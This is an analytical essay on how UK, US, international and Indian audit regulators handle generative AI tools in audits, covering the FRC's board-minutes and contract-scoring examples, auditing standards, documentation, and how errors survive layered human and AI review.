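In the FRC's first example, a firm builds a tool that summarises a year of board minutes and points the auditor to the passages that seem most relevant. The design guards against omissions, distortions and hallucinations. Specialists write the prompts, instructing the model to follow the headings in the minutes, include matters of uncertain relevance, add nothing that is not in the minutes and cite the source passage for every part of the summary. An auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult the central team.

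The firm plans to use the tool across its UK practice, so it tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts when early tests reveal faults. It then trains staff to know the remaining faults, and warns them that the tool tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong.

After these steps, the auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate, and study the cited passages more closely where the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew about the company or affects the risk assessment.

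But this gives up much of the time the tool might save. If the minutes run to 250 pages and take five hours to read, and the summary takes another half hour, the tool lengthens the job unless the auditor then reads some pages faster or spends less time on follow-up.

The FRC explains that the tool is meant to improve the auditor's reading of the minutes, not replace it. The auditor can concentrate on the areas that matter most, and the summary may reveal something the auditor would have missed, such as a theme that emerges only over several meetings. The firm in the FRC's hypothetical example considered a lighter review in which nobody read the minutes. It accepted that a more complex system might, in theory, produce summaries good enough for this, but doubted that current models could do so consistently. It judged that a simple tool combined with a human reading would reach appropriate confidence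 more efficiently. The firm would also have tolerated fewer errors when certifying the tool if auditors were not going to read the minutes.

That judgement dates from March 2026, and better models may eventually change it. The caution still looks reasonable, because even the best model seldom met every criterion in the test of long professional documents described earlier.

Even the full reading can miss what the summary omits, because the auditor uses the summary to help decide which pages to focus on. If the summary leaves out an £8 million lawsuit, nothing in it conflicts with the auditor's knowledge or affects the risk assessment, so neither trigger for a closer look applies. Only the general reading can find the lawsuit, and the auditor starts that reading with an idea of what is important that doesn't include it. The design's protection against omissions therefore depends on how carefully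 people read a document after reading its summary.

A senior may find it hard to judge from the workpaper how carefully the auditor read the minutes. In the FRC's example, the auditor records on the audit file that the tool helped to focus the review of the minutes, and how its output influenced further work and the conclusions. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally. A workpaper could meet these requirements whether the auditor had read all 250 pages carefully or skimmed most of them.

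### Contract selection: nobody checks every classification

The second example reverses the arrangement. The contract-scoring tool reads every contract, and auditors test in detail only those that score above a threshold.

Some signs of risk are explicit in the contract, such as a bonus, a refund right or an unusually long term. The model labels them, and the tool records whether each contract has them. Other signs require the model to evaluate the contract, for example to determine whether it contains several distinct promises to the customer, or whether the customer gains control of the purchase gradually or all at once. Each of these signs has its own prompt. Conventional software then combines the results into a score, using weights that the firm's accounting and audit specialists helped to set.

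In the FRC's hypothetical firm, the audit team reviews whether the tool's selection of contracts as a whole is consistent with the team's understanding of the company. The firm does not require anyone to check whether the tool classified each contract correctly. For example, if most of a company's revenue came from large construction projects and the tool selected only small maintenance contracts, the team should notice.

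The firm relies on its certification tests instead of individual checks. The FRC calls performance in testing a "good proxy" for performance in use because no person intervenes. The software that the firm tested for the contracts does the same job on every audit, whereas the quality of the final result for the board minutes depends on how well each auditor reads.

The contract test must provide the assurance about revenue that the firm needs and will not get from its other procedures. The firm judges how reliably the tool must find risky contracts from the amount of assurance required and how thoroughly auditors will examine each selected contract. It also compares the tool with other ways of choosing a risk-based sample. These are professional judgements, and the FRC does not claim that a firm can calculate them precisely.

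The firm can allow for some of the tool's errors by lowering the threshold. Suppose a refund right adds 3 points to a contract's score and a bonus adds 2, and the tool selects every contract that scores above 4. A contract with both terms scores 5 and goes to an auditor. If the tool overlooks the bonus, the contract scores 3 and is not selected. Lowering the threshold to 2 would include it, but would also include every contract with a refund right and no bonus, and perhaps triple the number that the team has to test. Even then, the tool would miss the contract if it overlooked the refund right instead, because the score would be only 2.

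### Where the contract design could fail

The certification tests are a good proxy only if the test contracts resemble those on live audits. The imagined firm therefore uses test contracts from different sectors, with different terminology and with many or few signs of risk, and makes sure that the tests cover every sign. It also restricts the tool to audits that meet set criteria. A real firm would still have to decide how to handle poorly scanned agreements and contracts whose meaning depends on several later amendments.

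The size of the test also matters. Suppose the testers include 60 risky contracts and the tool finds all 60. A tool that misses one risky contract in 20 on average would still find all 60 in about one of every 22 such tests. The result therefore makes a high miss rate unlikely, but does not show that the tool will miss almost nothing. The firm would know even less about how well the tool detects a sign of risk that appeared in only five of the contracts.

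Escalation is meant to help with difficult cases. The prompts instruct the model to request human judgement when it has low confidence about what to extract or how to evaluate it, and the auditor receives criteria for deciding. This concentrates people's time where it is most useful, but it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. An ambiguous refund clause might well be escalated to an auditor, but a clause that the model missed or misread with high confidence will not be.

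The FRC has the firm include some deliberately ambiguous contracts in certification to see whether the model escalates them. This is a useful test of cases that people find ambiguous, but a model may also make mistakes on clauses that a person would find clear. The choice of model probably matters too. In the Artificial Analysis tests described earlier, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed at facts they could not recall. Those tests measured recall, not contract reading, but a model that rarely signals when it lacks an answer is a poor candidate for a design that depends on such signals.

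The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to notice. If the tool wrongly selects a harmless contract, an auditor opens it, finds nothing and loses an hour. If it wrongly passes over a risky one, no one may ever read that contract. Feedback from the audit teams will therefore reveal false alarms much more readily than misses, and a firm that relied on this feedback could conclude that its tool is too cautious.

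The FRC partly addresses this by having firms train auditors to watch for signs of bad sorting while they test the selected contracts. Auditors can see which signs of risk the tool found in each contract, so if they find a refund right that it did not list, they have reason to suspect that it has missed others. This could expose a systematic fault, such as a failure to recognise a company's unusual wording, but not an isolated misreading in a contract that nobody opens. The example does not require the team to open any of the unselected contracts.

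In the tool's defence, the FRC points out that the contract test does not have to provide all the assurance about revenue. Other procedures may address the same risks, and the audit as a whole only has to provide reasonable assurance. The firm allows for imperfect extraction when it sets the threshold. A team that chose its sample without AI would not have opened every risky contract either.

The other procedures help only to the extent that they can detect what the tool misses. Comparing recorded sales with cash received may reveal a customer who never paid, but it will not reveal that a customer who did pay can still demand a refund. The procedures also need to fail independently. If the same model reads the contracts, drafts the revenue analysis and summarises the correspondence with customers, it may misinterpret the same term each time. The FRC recommends combining different models because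 they have different capabilities and biases. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) expects firms to rely increasingly on technology-generated outputs, which would make this kind of overlap more likely.

In this example, the FRC considers the main methodological danger to be that the firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts, and therefore how much assurance the procedure provides. Its remedies are the certification process and close work with audit and accounting specialists. However, if the test contracts were unrepresentative, the certification tests would themselves have caused the firm's overconfidence, and the specialists would have to recognise the problem from their own experience.

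### How practitioners received the guidance

According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the FRC developed the guidance through a working group with representatives from eight audit firms. In its announcement, the FRC described the document as the first of its kind from any audit regulator and as a codification of good practice. It also said that the guidance was not a response to identified quality deficiencies. "Good practice" here means what the regulator and firms consider sensible, and the guidance cites no trials showing that the practices improve audits.

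The fullest published assessment of the FRC's guidance is ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), which draws on interviews with three practitioners, all of whom found the guidance useful. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, liked its division of risks into deficient output, misused output and non-compliant methodology because it gives firms a place to start. He expected misuse to be particularly tricky because auditors need to learn both how to use the software and how much judgement and scepticism to apply to its output.

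Clark's main complaint was that automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". The term appears in several places, including the descriptions of review and oversight, but his criticism is fair in substance. The FRC tells firms to train staff in strategies for avoiding the bias without saying what those strategies are, which is a large gap in a framework that often relies on a person to notice the software's mistakes.

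He also wanted more advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI tools now used in audits are features added to existing products. An audit firm may be able to test such a feature, but it has little control over the design and may not know when the vendor changes the model. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, raised a related concern that smaller firms lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes, and depend heavily on outside providers. By the FRC's logic, a firm that can do less testing should do more review, so small firms may need to spend more time reviewing AI outputs than larger firms do, despite having fewer staff.

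Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026) noted that the Netherlands had no comparable guidelines. It also reported similar concerns among observers that heavy investment by the largest firms was widening the gap with smaller ones.

Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, audit data analytics director at RSM UK and a member of the working group, told ICAEW that there was healthy demand for the guidance but that some readers had found it quite dense. He advised ordinary auditors, who are not its intended readers, to concentrate on the two examples. He also stressed that no firm can guarantee the right output every time, because the possible inputs vary too much. For data analysis, he recommended building rules-based software alongside generative AI.

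Lawyers paid more attention to what a firm would have to prove after something went wrong. Kingsley Napley (2026) considered the framework more detailed and mature than the FRC's guidance of the year before. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, wrote that in an investigation the regulator would expect records of what testing was done before deployment, how the outputs were reviewed and why the team considered them reliable. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, had already said "You can't blame it on the box", as quoted in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*.

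India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, has since issued guidance that is firmer on two of the points Clark raised. Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks* reports that the regulator tells firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool themselves, and warns that excessive reliance on machine output may amount to a failure of professional competence and due care. The regulator also wants the checks to reflect the risk, so a simple translation tool needs less scrutiny than an agent that selects and tests audit samples.

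The FRC is now looking at how firms put such designs into practice. It has opened a "sandbox", a programme in which firms talk to the regulator about tools that are ready for testing or limited use. According to ICAEW's *Last chance for audit firms to join FRC’s tech and AI sandbox* (2026), the discussions may cover testing, controls and the role of the human in the loop. The FRC also plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in their audits, and to publish examples of good practice.

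## What auditing standards require and who is responsible

The standards on auditing, quality management and ethics bind audit firms, but the FRC's guidance does not. *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, from the California Society of CPAs (CalCPA), notes that firms use AI tools widely but older standards still largely govern them. Firms therefore have to work out how duties written with human staff in mind apply to a workpaper that a language model drafted.

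### The international standards

ISQM 1, the IAASB's quality management standard, applies to the firm as a whole. A firm must identify what could harm the quality of its audits, respond to those risks and monitor whether its responses work. As part of this, it must obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and make sure staff use it appropriately. Certification is one way to meet that duty.

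ISA 220 (Revised) applies to the individual audit. The engagement partner must take responsibility for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work, and must adjust the amount of each to suit the audit. The partner can delegate much of this, but must personally review the records of significant matters and judgements. Before signing the opinion, the partner must determine that the team has obtained enough appropriate evidence.

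The warning about automation bias is in the same standard's explanatory material, which also lists overconfidence and confirmation bias. Auditors must consider this material when they apply the standard, but it does not create a separate duty, so a partner without a specific procedure against automation bias has not broken a rule for that reason alone.

The international ethics code, issued by the IAASB's partner board, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, requires an accountant who intends to use a technology's output to determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. Relevant factors include whether the accountant can understand and explain the technology, whether anyone has tested it for that purpose and how heavily the work will rely on it. This duty falls on individuals as well as firms. A junior accountant can give weight to the firm's approval of a tool, but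 still has to consider whether the tool suits the task.

The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists several problems that make the quality management standards hard to apply, including opaque models, tools that audit teams obtain or build without their firm's approval, and vendors that withhold details of their software to protect their intellectual property. The IAASB also understands that some leaders of smaller firms are reluctant to buy tools from vendors because they fear regulatory scrutiny. It gave all these issues high priority.

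### The US standards

Under AS 1201, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, the partner and those who help supervise must review team members' work to evaluate whether each person did and documented it, whether the procedure met its objective and whether the results support the conclusion. An AI tool is not a team member, so its draft presumably counts as the work of the junior who used it. How much supervision the junior needs depends on the company, the risk of misstatement, the nature of the work and the junior's knowledge and skill. The standard does not list the reliability of the junior's software as a separate factor, although a supervisor could reasonably treat it as part of the nature of the work.

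AS 1105 requires audit evidence to be sufficient, relevant and reliable. In the revenue example, the evidence is the contract. The tool's draft only describes it, so an accurate draft is of little use if the contract file is unreliable. The PCAOB amended this standard and a related one to reduce the risk that auditors who use software to analyse electronic information will issue opinions without enough appropriate evidence. One new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to its auditor, such as customers' purchase orders. The auditor has to evaluate whether that information is reliable, including whether the company altered it, even if a language model has summarised it accurately.

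QC 1000 is the PCAOB's counterpart to ISQM 1. It requires firms to identify their own risks and design policies and procedures to guard against them, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025). The PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 in September, partly to reduce costs. A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to look for similar deficiencies in others only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion.

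This could matter for AI tools because a single faulty prompt may affect hundreds of audits. If a tool missed refund clauses that were important to the revenue conclusion, the firm would still have to check its other audits. It might not have to if it judged the faulty output too minor to affect the evidence, and it would base that judgement on the one audit it had examined.

| Standard | What it covers | Effective date |
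|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 | The firm's quality management | 15 December 2022 |
| ISA 220 (Revised) | Direction, supervision and review of an audit | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022 |
| Ethics code, technology provisions | Use of a technology's output | 15 December 2024 |
| AS 1201, latest changes to the partner's duties | Supervision and review | Fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
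| AS 1105, technology amendments | Audit evidence | Fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| AS 1215, latest amendments | Documentation | 15 December 2026 |
| QC 1000, as amended | The firm's quality control | 15 December 2026 |

### What has to be on file

Suppose an AI tool reads 40 customer contracts, lists their terms and drafts the conclusion that the company recorded its revenue in the right year. A junior auditor compares the entries for 15 contracts with the originals and corrects two entries. A senior auditor then approves the workpaper.

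In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires documentation detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, when, how extensively and with what results. The standard does not mention AI, prompts or model versions. But a workpaper implying that a person had read all 40 contracts would mislead that auditor about the nature and extent of the work. An accurate one would name the tool that extracted the terms of all 40 and state that the junior checked 15. It would also record the two corrections, because two errors in 15 contracts suggest there may be more in the other 25.

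The audit file must identify the contracts inspected and include copies or abstracts of the significant ones. Because an abstract is a summary of the relevant terms, a team could arguably comply by filing the AI tool's summary. But a later reviewer could not check that summary against the contracts unless the file also included copies of them.

Auditors must also keep any information they have identified that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. If the tool flagged a right to a refund in a large contract and the junior decided that it did not affect the accounting, the team should keep both the flag and the reasoning on file. The duty does not apply if the tool missed the refund right and nobody else noticed it, because the team has not identified any contradictory information.

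The reviewer's evaluation is documented in much less detail. AS 1215 requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it and the dates. ISA 230, the international standard on documentation, also requires the extent of the review, but according to its explanatory material this means recording which work the person reviewed. Neither standard specifically requires the senior to record having opened six contracts and recalculated two amounts, so the file may show only a name and a date even though the senior has a duty to evaluate the work.

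The partner and the other supervisors must complete their reviews before the firm releases its audit report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45 before a recent change that the Securities and Exchange Commission describes in a notice on the PCAOB's standards (SEC). After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. The firm keeps the file for at least seven years.

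If an inspector later doubts that anyone checked the contracts, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that the team did enough work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The junior therefore has good reason to record which 15 contracts they opened, even though no rule on AI requires it.

Under AS 1215, firms may document matters such as staff training in a central repository if the audit file refers to it, but matters specific to one audit belong on that audit's file. The standard's examples do not include AI tools. The FRC's June 2025 guidance on AI allows a similar division in the UK. The firm can keep central records of how it developed, tested and approved a tool, while the audit file covers how the team used it on that audit.

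The September amendments to QC 1000 cut the retention period for quality-control documentation from seven years to five. If a firm classifies its central records of a tool's certification tests as quality-control documentation, it could discard them while it still has to keep workpapers that relied on the tool. An investigator could then see that the audit team had relied on an approved tool, but not why the firm had approved it.

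### Accountability and detection

Regulators agree that people remain responsible for the audit whatever tools they use. Board Agenda reported that when the FRC issued its March 2026 guidance, Mark Babington said "the firms and responsible individuals" were accountable for audit quality. A responsible individual is someone authorised to sign audit opinions in the UK. India's audit regulator calls this responsibility "non-delegable", according to Financial Express.

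The Indian regulator also wants auditors to be able to explain any technology material to their approach. Business Standard's *AI cannot replace auditor judgement, flags automation bias in audits* quotes the regulator's warning that "fluent and well-presented machine output" is likely to invite automation bias. The regulator makes both audit teams and their reviewers responsible for countering this bias.

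US officials take a similar view of the human role. In the 2025 speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB board member suggested that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better term than "human in the loop", and feared that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking and scepticism. The PCAOB's current chair, Jim Logothetis, sounds more optimistic. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that he thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job.

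This agreement establishes who is responsible for a missed error, but it does not show that anyone catches errors. For example, a partner who signs a clean opinion that relies on a misread contract is clearly responsible, but the financial statements are still wrong.

Accountability may indirectly improve the detection of errors. A partner who could be fined or lose the right to sign audits has a reason to insist on careful checking, and the firm has a reason to pay for it. But the threat works only to the extent that errors come to light, and the person most clearly accountable is often the one who works least directly with the documents.

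Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, now works at Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around AI. The firm wants "machine checking machine", with a person still accountable for the opinion. The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* reports that her biggest concerns about this approach are hallucinations and automation bias. She advises finance chiefs to ask their auditors, "How do you know the AI output is correct?" A partner's signature does not show how the auditor knows this. Ho has a commercial interest in AI-based audits, so she is probably not raising these concerns to discourage them.

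### What regulators have done since mid-2026

The FRC has continued to publish detailed, non-binding guidance. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, reported that in November 2026 it issued guidance on staying independent while using technology, including AI. According to Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, the FRC does not ban the use of AI but warns that sharing AI-derived insights with the audited company can threaten the auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence. For example, an auditor's tool might sort a company's contracts by accounting treatment. If the company adopted the results in its own records, the auditor could end up auditing work that its own software had done.

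Board Agenda reported in March 2026 that the FRC would rely more on firms' own quality management and carry out fewer formal inspections. A firm's internal checks on its AI tools will therefore matter more.

In December 2025, the IAASB decided to write non-authoritative guidance, which adds no requirements, to help firms apply its existing quality management standards. The IAASB reasoned that it could produce guidance faster than new standards and update it as the technology changed. In April 2026, it set up an expert group to support the work, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Expert Group Terms of Reference* (2026).

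The first of four guides came out in November. It explains what counts as an AI-enabled tool, which duties belong to the firm and which to the audit team, and how firms can assess the risks. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, a guide to checks before deployment should follow in January or February 2027. The guide most useful to reviewers, on use and oversight during audits, should come in April or May. The IAASB plans to cover monitoring after deployment in a combined edition that summer.

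In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revisions to three of its binding standards, on responses to risk, audit evidence and analytical procedures. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) notes that the revisions include a new definition of audit evidence and more emphasis on the intended purpose of each procedure. The proposals deal with technology in general.

The PCAOB has relied mainly on research and on standards that apply whatever technology the auditor uses. In June 2026 it asked the public for the first time what standards it should work on. It also created a process for firms to consult it, which should provide more timely and consistent guidance, according to *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process* (Hagy, 2026).

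None of the five standard-setting projects on the PCAOB's current agenda is specifically about AI, although those on fraud and on companies' ability to stay in business may consider technology. The general project on data and technology is still at the research stage. The agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, also includes planned staff guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and their auditors. The PCAOB does not define the term, but presumably means what other regulators call AI. The guidance would not be binding. The PCAOB's earlier *Staff Guidance* on electronic evidence states that it gives the staff's views and is not a rule of the Board.

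Auditors of private companies in the United States follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA issued its own guidance on AI in financial reporting and audits in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*).

### Are principles enough?

One argument for keeping standards broad is that technology changes quickly. A rule written two years ago for chatbots might have regulated each prompt and answer, and would fit poorly with an agent that decides its own next steps. A duty to supervise work and obtain enough evidence applies to both. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* began with the hypothesis that the existing principles, with additional support, could provide a robust foundation. Participants in the IAASB's roundtables broadly agreed, calling the quality management standards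 "resilient".

Recent US experience also shows that a specific rule can create uncertainty. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents firms that audit US public companies, wrote to the PCAOB about paragraph .10A less than six months before the paragraph took effect. Its members still had unanswered questions, and some were worried about their ability to comply. The PCAOB has since issued a policy statement on how to implement the paragraph. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended further research on technology, while giving priority to projects on subjects such as fraud and auditor independence. The firms it represents have an interest in waiting because they would bear the cost of new rules, but their difficulties with .10A are still real.

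Critics of the PCAOB's approach argue that firms cannot tell what will satisfy an inspector. In November 2025, Ho, who was still on the board, said the PCAOB had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Another speech from that autumn, PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), pointed to clear guidance from other major regulators and warned that the PCAOB could inadvertently discourage useful technology. The following spring, commenters urged the PCAOB in dozens of public letters to put AI near the top of its agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

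When duties are vague, a cautious small firm may avoid a useful tool because it does not know how much testing a regulator will expect, while a bolder firm may decide that a quick look at the output counts as review. The IAASB found that practices such as tiered certification and escalating unusual results to a person varied significantly across firms. Roundtable participants wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently.

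The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ho asked for principles-based guidance, and the roundtable participants who called the standards resilient also wanted more practical detail. Neither asked for a rule that reviewers must open, say, a fifth of the documents a tool cites. Inspectors could easily enforce such a rule, but it would require needless work on some simple tasks and wouldn't help reviewers find a lawsuit that the tool left out of its summary.

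A narrower rule could require the file to show what the reviewer compared with the source documents and what they corrected. Reviewers could still choose their own methods, and firms would have data on how often reviewers find errors. Some reviewers would fill in the record mechanically, and even an honest record would not include the errors they missed. To count those, a firm would need a second, independent check of the same work.

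## How an undetected error lowers audit quality

An error that gets past review weakens an audit if it leads the team to do too little work or to believe something untrue about the accounts. The team may miss a risk and so plan no test for it. It may also think a test provided more evidence than it did, or accept the wrong accounting treatment. The team has a fair chance of catching some of these errors in later work, but very little chance of catching others.

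### A risk that nobody identifies

Auditors choose their tests by working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2110* governs this step, and under *AS 1101*, the higher the risk of material misstatement, the more evidence the team has to collect. An AI error at this stage can therefore do damage even if it only understates a risk. If an AI summary describes an expected breach of a loan condition as a routine discussion of banking, the team may still test the loan but collect too little evidence.

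Omissions are worse than other errors because they leave later reviewers nothing to check. For example, a manufacturer's board minutes might record an £8 million lawsuit that the tool's summary leaves out. If the auditor who reads the minutes also misses it, the team has no reason to ask whether the company should have recorded a provision or disclosed the claim. No one will prepare a workpaper on the lawsuit, so the senior, the manager and the partner could catch the omission only by noticing that the workpaper is missing.

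The team may still learn of the lawsuit in other ways, such as from the company's lawyers. The FRC notes that reading the minutes is only one of the ways an auditor assesses risk. It also warns that auditors may mistake the summary for a complete account of the company's year and skip some of the other procedures, which are the most likely to reveal the omission.

### A test that proves less than it seems to

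Sometimes the team has identified the risk and carried out the planned test, but the evidence is weaker than the workpaper implies. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, calls this nonsampling risk, which covers everything that can go wrong apart from drawing an unrepresentative sample. An auditor may choose an unsuitable procedure, or examine a misstated document and not recognise the misstatement. Testing every item does not remove this risk. A tool that misreads refund clauses adds to it, and so does a reviewer who fails to catch the misreading.

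A missed error in a sample matters more than its size suggests, because auditors project the errors they find onto the items they did not test. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor tests 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. If an AI tool had misread the documents behind the $3,000 and nobody had noticed, the auditor would have projected no overstatement. If the tolerable misstatement for the account was $50,000, the misreading would have reversed the auditor's conclusion.

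In tests of a company's controls, even fewer items can change the auditor's conclusion. In another PCAOB example, the auditor will rely on a control if it fails no more than 5 per cent of the time. Finding no failures in a sample of 60 would support relying on it, but two might not. If a tool reads 58 of 60 approval forms correctly but overlooks missing signatures on the other two, the team may rely on a control that it should not trust and do less testing elsewhere.

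Other audit work may expose the error. Credit notes issued after the year end may show that customers had refund rights, and a senior who opens a few contracts may happen to find one that the tool misread. But the audit file contains little sign of the error. Auditors have to reconsider their risk assessment when a sample turns out worse than expected, but nothing prompts them to do so when the result is falsely clean.

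### A wrong accounting conclusion

In the third case, the team has seen the misstatement and agreed with it. An example is the three-year contract for hosted software, where the tool would record the whole fee on signing. Suppose the fee is £3.6 million, access starts on 1 October, and the junior and the senior accept the tool's conclusion. By the year end on 31 December, the company has provided three months of access and should have recorded £300,000, so revenue is £3.3 million too high.

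These errors should be the easiest to catch later, since the reasoning is written down and difficult accounting questions go to the most experienced people. On a contract of this size, the manager and partner would probably check the conclusion themselves, and the engagement quality reviewer might too. But Accountancy Age's *FRC highlights flaws in audit engagement review processes* (2016) reported that in a tenth of the audits it examined, the regulator found weaknesses that the firms' own quality reviewers, the last layer of review, had missed. Those weaknesses were of all kinds, and the audits predate generative AI.

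If nobody objects to the conclusion, it may carry over into later audits. The FRC lists earlier workpapers among the sources that an AI tool may use while it runs. In next year's audit, the tool could retrieve the memo, repeat its conclusion and cite the memo as support.

### When a missed error does no harm

Many missed errors do not affect the outcome of the audit. A tool may get a contract's renewal date wrong when the accounting does not depend on that date. Another procedure may find a misstatement that the tool missed, or the company's accounts may be correct despite the tool's error.

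In that last case, the auditor gives the correct opinion. Audit risk concerns only materially misstated statements, so nothing has gone wrong by that measure. The audit is still poor if the team lacked the evidence it needed. An inspector would be right to object, because the team would have signed the same opinion if the revenue figure had been false.

Small errors are harmless only if their total is also small. Auditors have to add the misstatements they know of to those they have projected from samples and consider whether the sum is material, but that sum leaves out misstatements that nobody noticed.

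### How many errors survive review

The expected number of deficient outputs left after review is

**N × p × (1 − d)**

where N is the number of outputs, p is the share that are deficient and d is the reviewer's detection rate. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a tool extracts 1,000 contract terms and 4 per cent of them are deficient. That makes 40 errors. A reviewer who catches 75 per cent of them finds 30 and leaves 10.

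Halving the tool's error rate to 2 per cent would leave five undetected errors if the reviewer still caught the same share. If the detection rate fell to 50 per cent because errors had become rare, ten would remain, as many as before the tool improved. Such a fall is plausible. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites earlier research on searches such as baggage screening, where people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

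The formula is easy to misapply because N has to include terms that the tool failed to extract, such as a missed refund clause, and these are not among the 1,000 terms on the list. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1 per cent of the 960 correct terms, that creates about 10 new errors and doubles the number in the final workpaper. Finally, the formula counts every error equally, regardless of its size. The ten errors that the reviewer misses could all be trivial, or one could be a refund right that covers a tenth of the year's sales.

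A firm can estimate p by testing the tool, but d is harder to estimate, and rates measured in other fields may not apply to audit.

### Why a second reviewer may catch few of the rest

Audit firms deal with missed errors largely by adding another layer of review. In the same illustration, a second reviewer who also catches 75 per cent, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, would leave two or three of the ten errors the first missed. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same kinds of error and catches only 20 per cent of them, eight are left. The two reviewers together would then have caught 80 per cent of the original errors, rather than the 94 per cent or so that the firm might have expected.

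A second reviewer can be as able and diligent as the first and still detect only 20 per cent of the remaining errors. Suppose that 28 of the 40 errors are obvious enough for anyone to catch, and that the other 12 are subtle omissions that any reviewer has a one-in-five chance of finding. The first reviewer catches about 30 errors, or 75 per cent. That leaves about ten, nearly all of them subtle, and the second reviewer finds about two.

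*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), an article on medical AI, describes a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. The year before, two other researchers had offered the explanation that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program.

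Amoei and colleagues also show how to check whether errors overlap. In their invented example, a clinician errs in 9.5 per cent of cases and a model in 7.5 per cent. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases (9.5 per cent of 7.5 per cent). Both are wrong in 1.5 per cent, about twice as many, so each is a weaker check on the other than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

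Reviewers can also influence one another. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) tested experimentally whether knowing the partner's view changes how auditors interpret evidence when judging whether a company can stay in business. In *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, Kim summarises the result as a subconscious bias towards the supervisor's view. An AI draft may affect a whole team in a similar way, because the junior and the senior both start from its wording, although neither work tested this.

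Sharing a task can also reduce effort. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who checked an automated system in pairs, and expected only the team's result to count, each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the pairs did no better than one person, but they did outperform one person when participants expected feedback on their own performance.

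Cymek's results are more encouraging. Participants searched images for a rare target, and some of them saw marks that supposedly came from a highly reliable first inspector. These second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with about 9 for participants acting as first inspectors. In the last quarter of the experiment the marks disappeared, as if the first inspector had grown tired. Pairs then found about six of the nine targets, while people working alone found about three. The second look remained valuable, at least for targets that anyone could recognise on sight, but this may not hold for accounting errors that take technical knowledge to recognise.

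The audit evidence also gives some support to layered review. *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found that seniors caught more mechanical errors and managers more conceptual ones, so the two complemented each other. However, real teams caught fewer mechanical errors than seniors and managers who worked separately and whose results were then combined. Both findings held only for auditors working in the industry they specialised in, and outside it they were not effective at detecting either type of error.

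A second AI model may provide only a limited independent check on the first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, found that AI reviewers of the same paper tended to raise overlapping criticisms, so a second or third often added little. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model from another developer will share fewer of the first model's errors when reviewing software code, but still needs something outside the code to check the code against. In an audit, that would be the contract or the accounting standard. A second model that sees only a summary of the board minutes cannot discover a lawsuit that the summary omits.

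The order of work also affects a model's output. Amoei and colleagues cite a medical trial in which a model that answered after the doctor repeated the doctor's entire list of diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases. When the model answered first, the figure was 3 per cent.

### From missed errors to audit risk

The audit risk model connects the quality of a procedure to the chance of a wrong opinion:

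**audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk**

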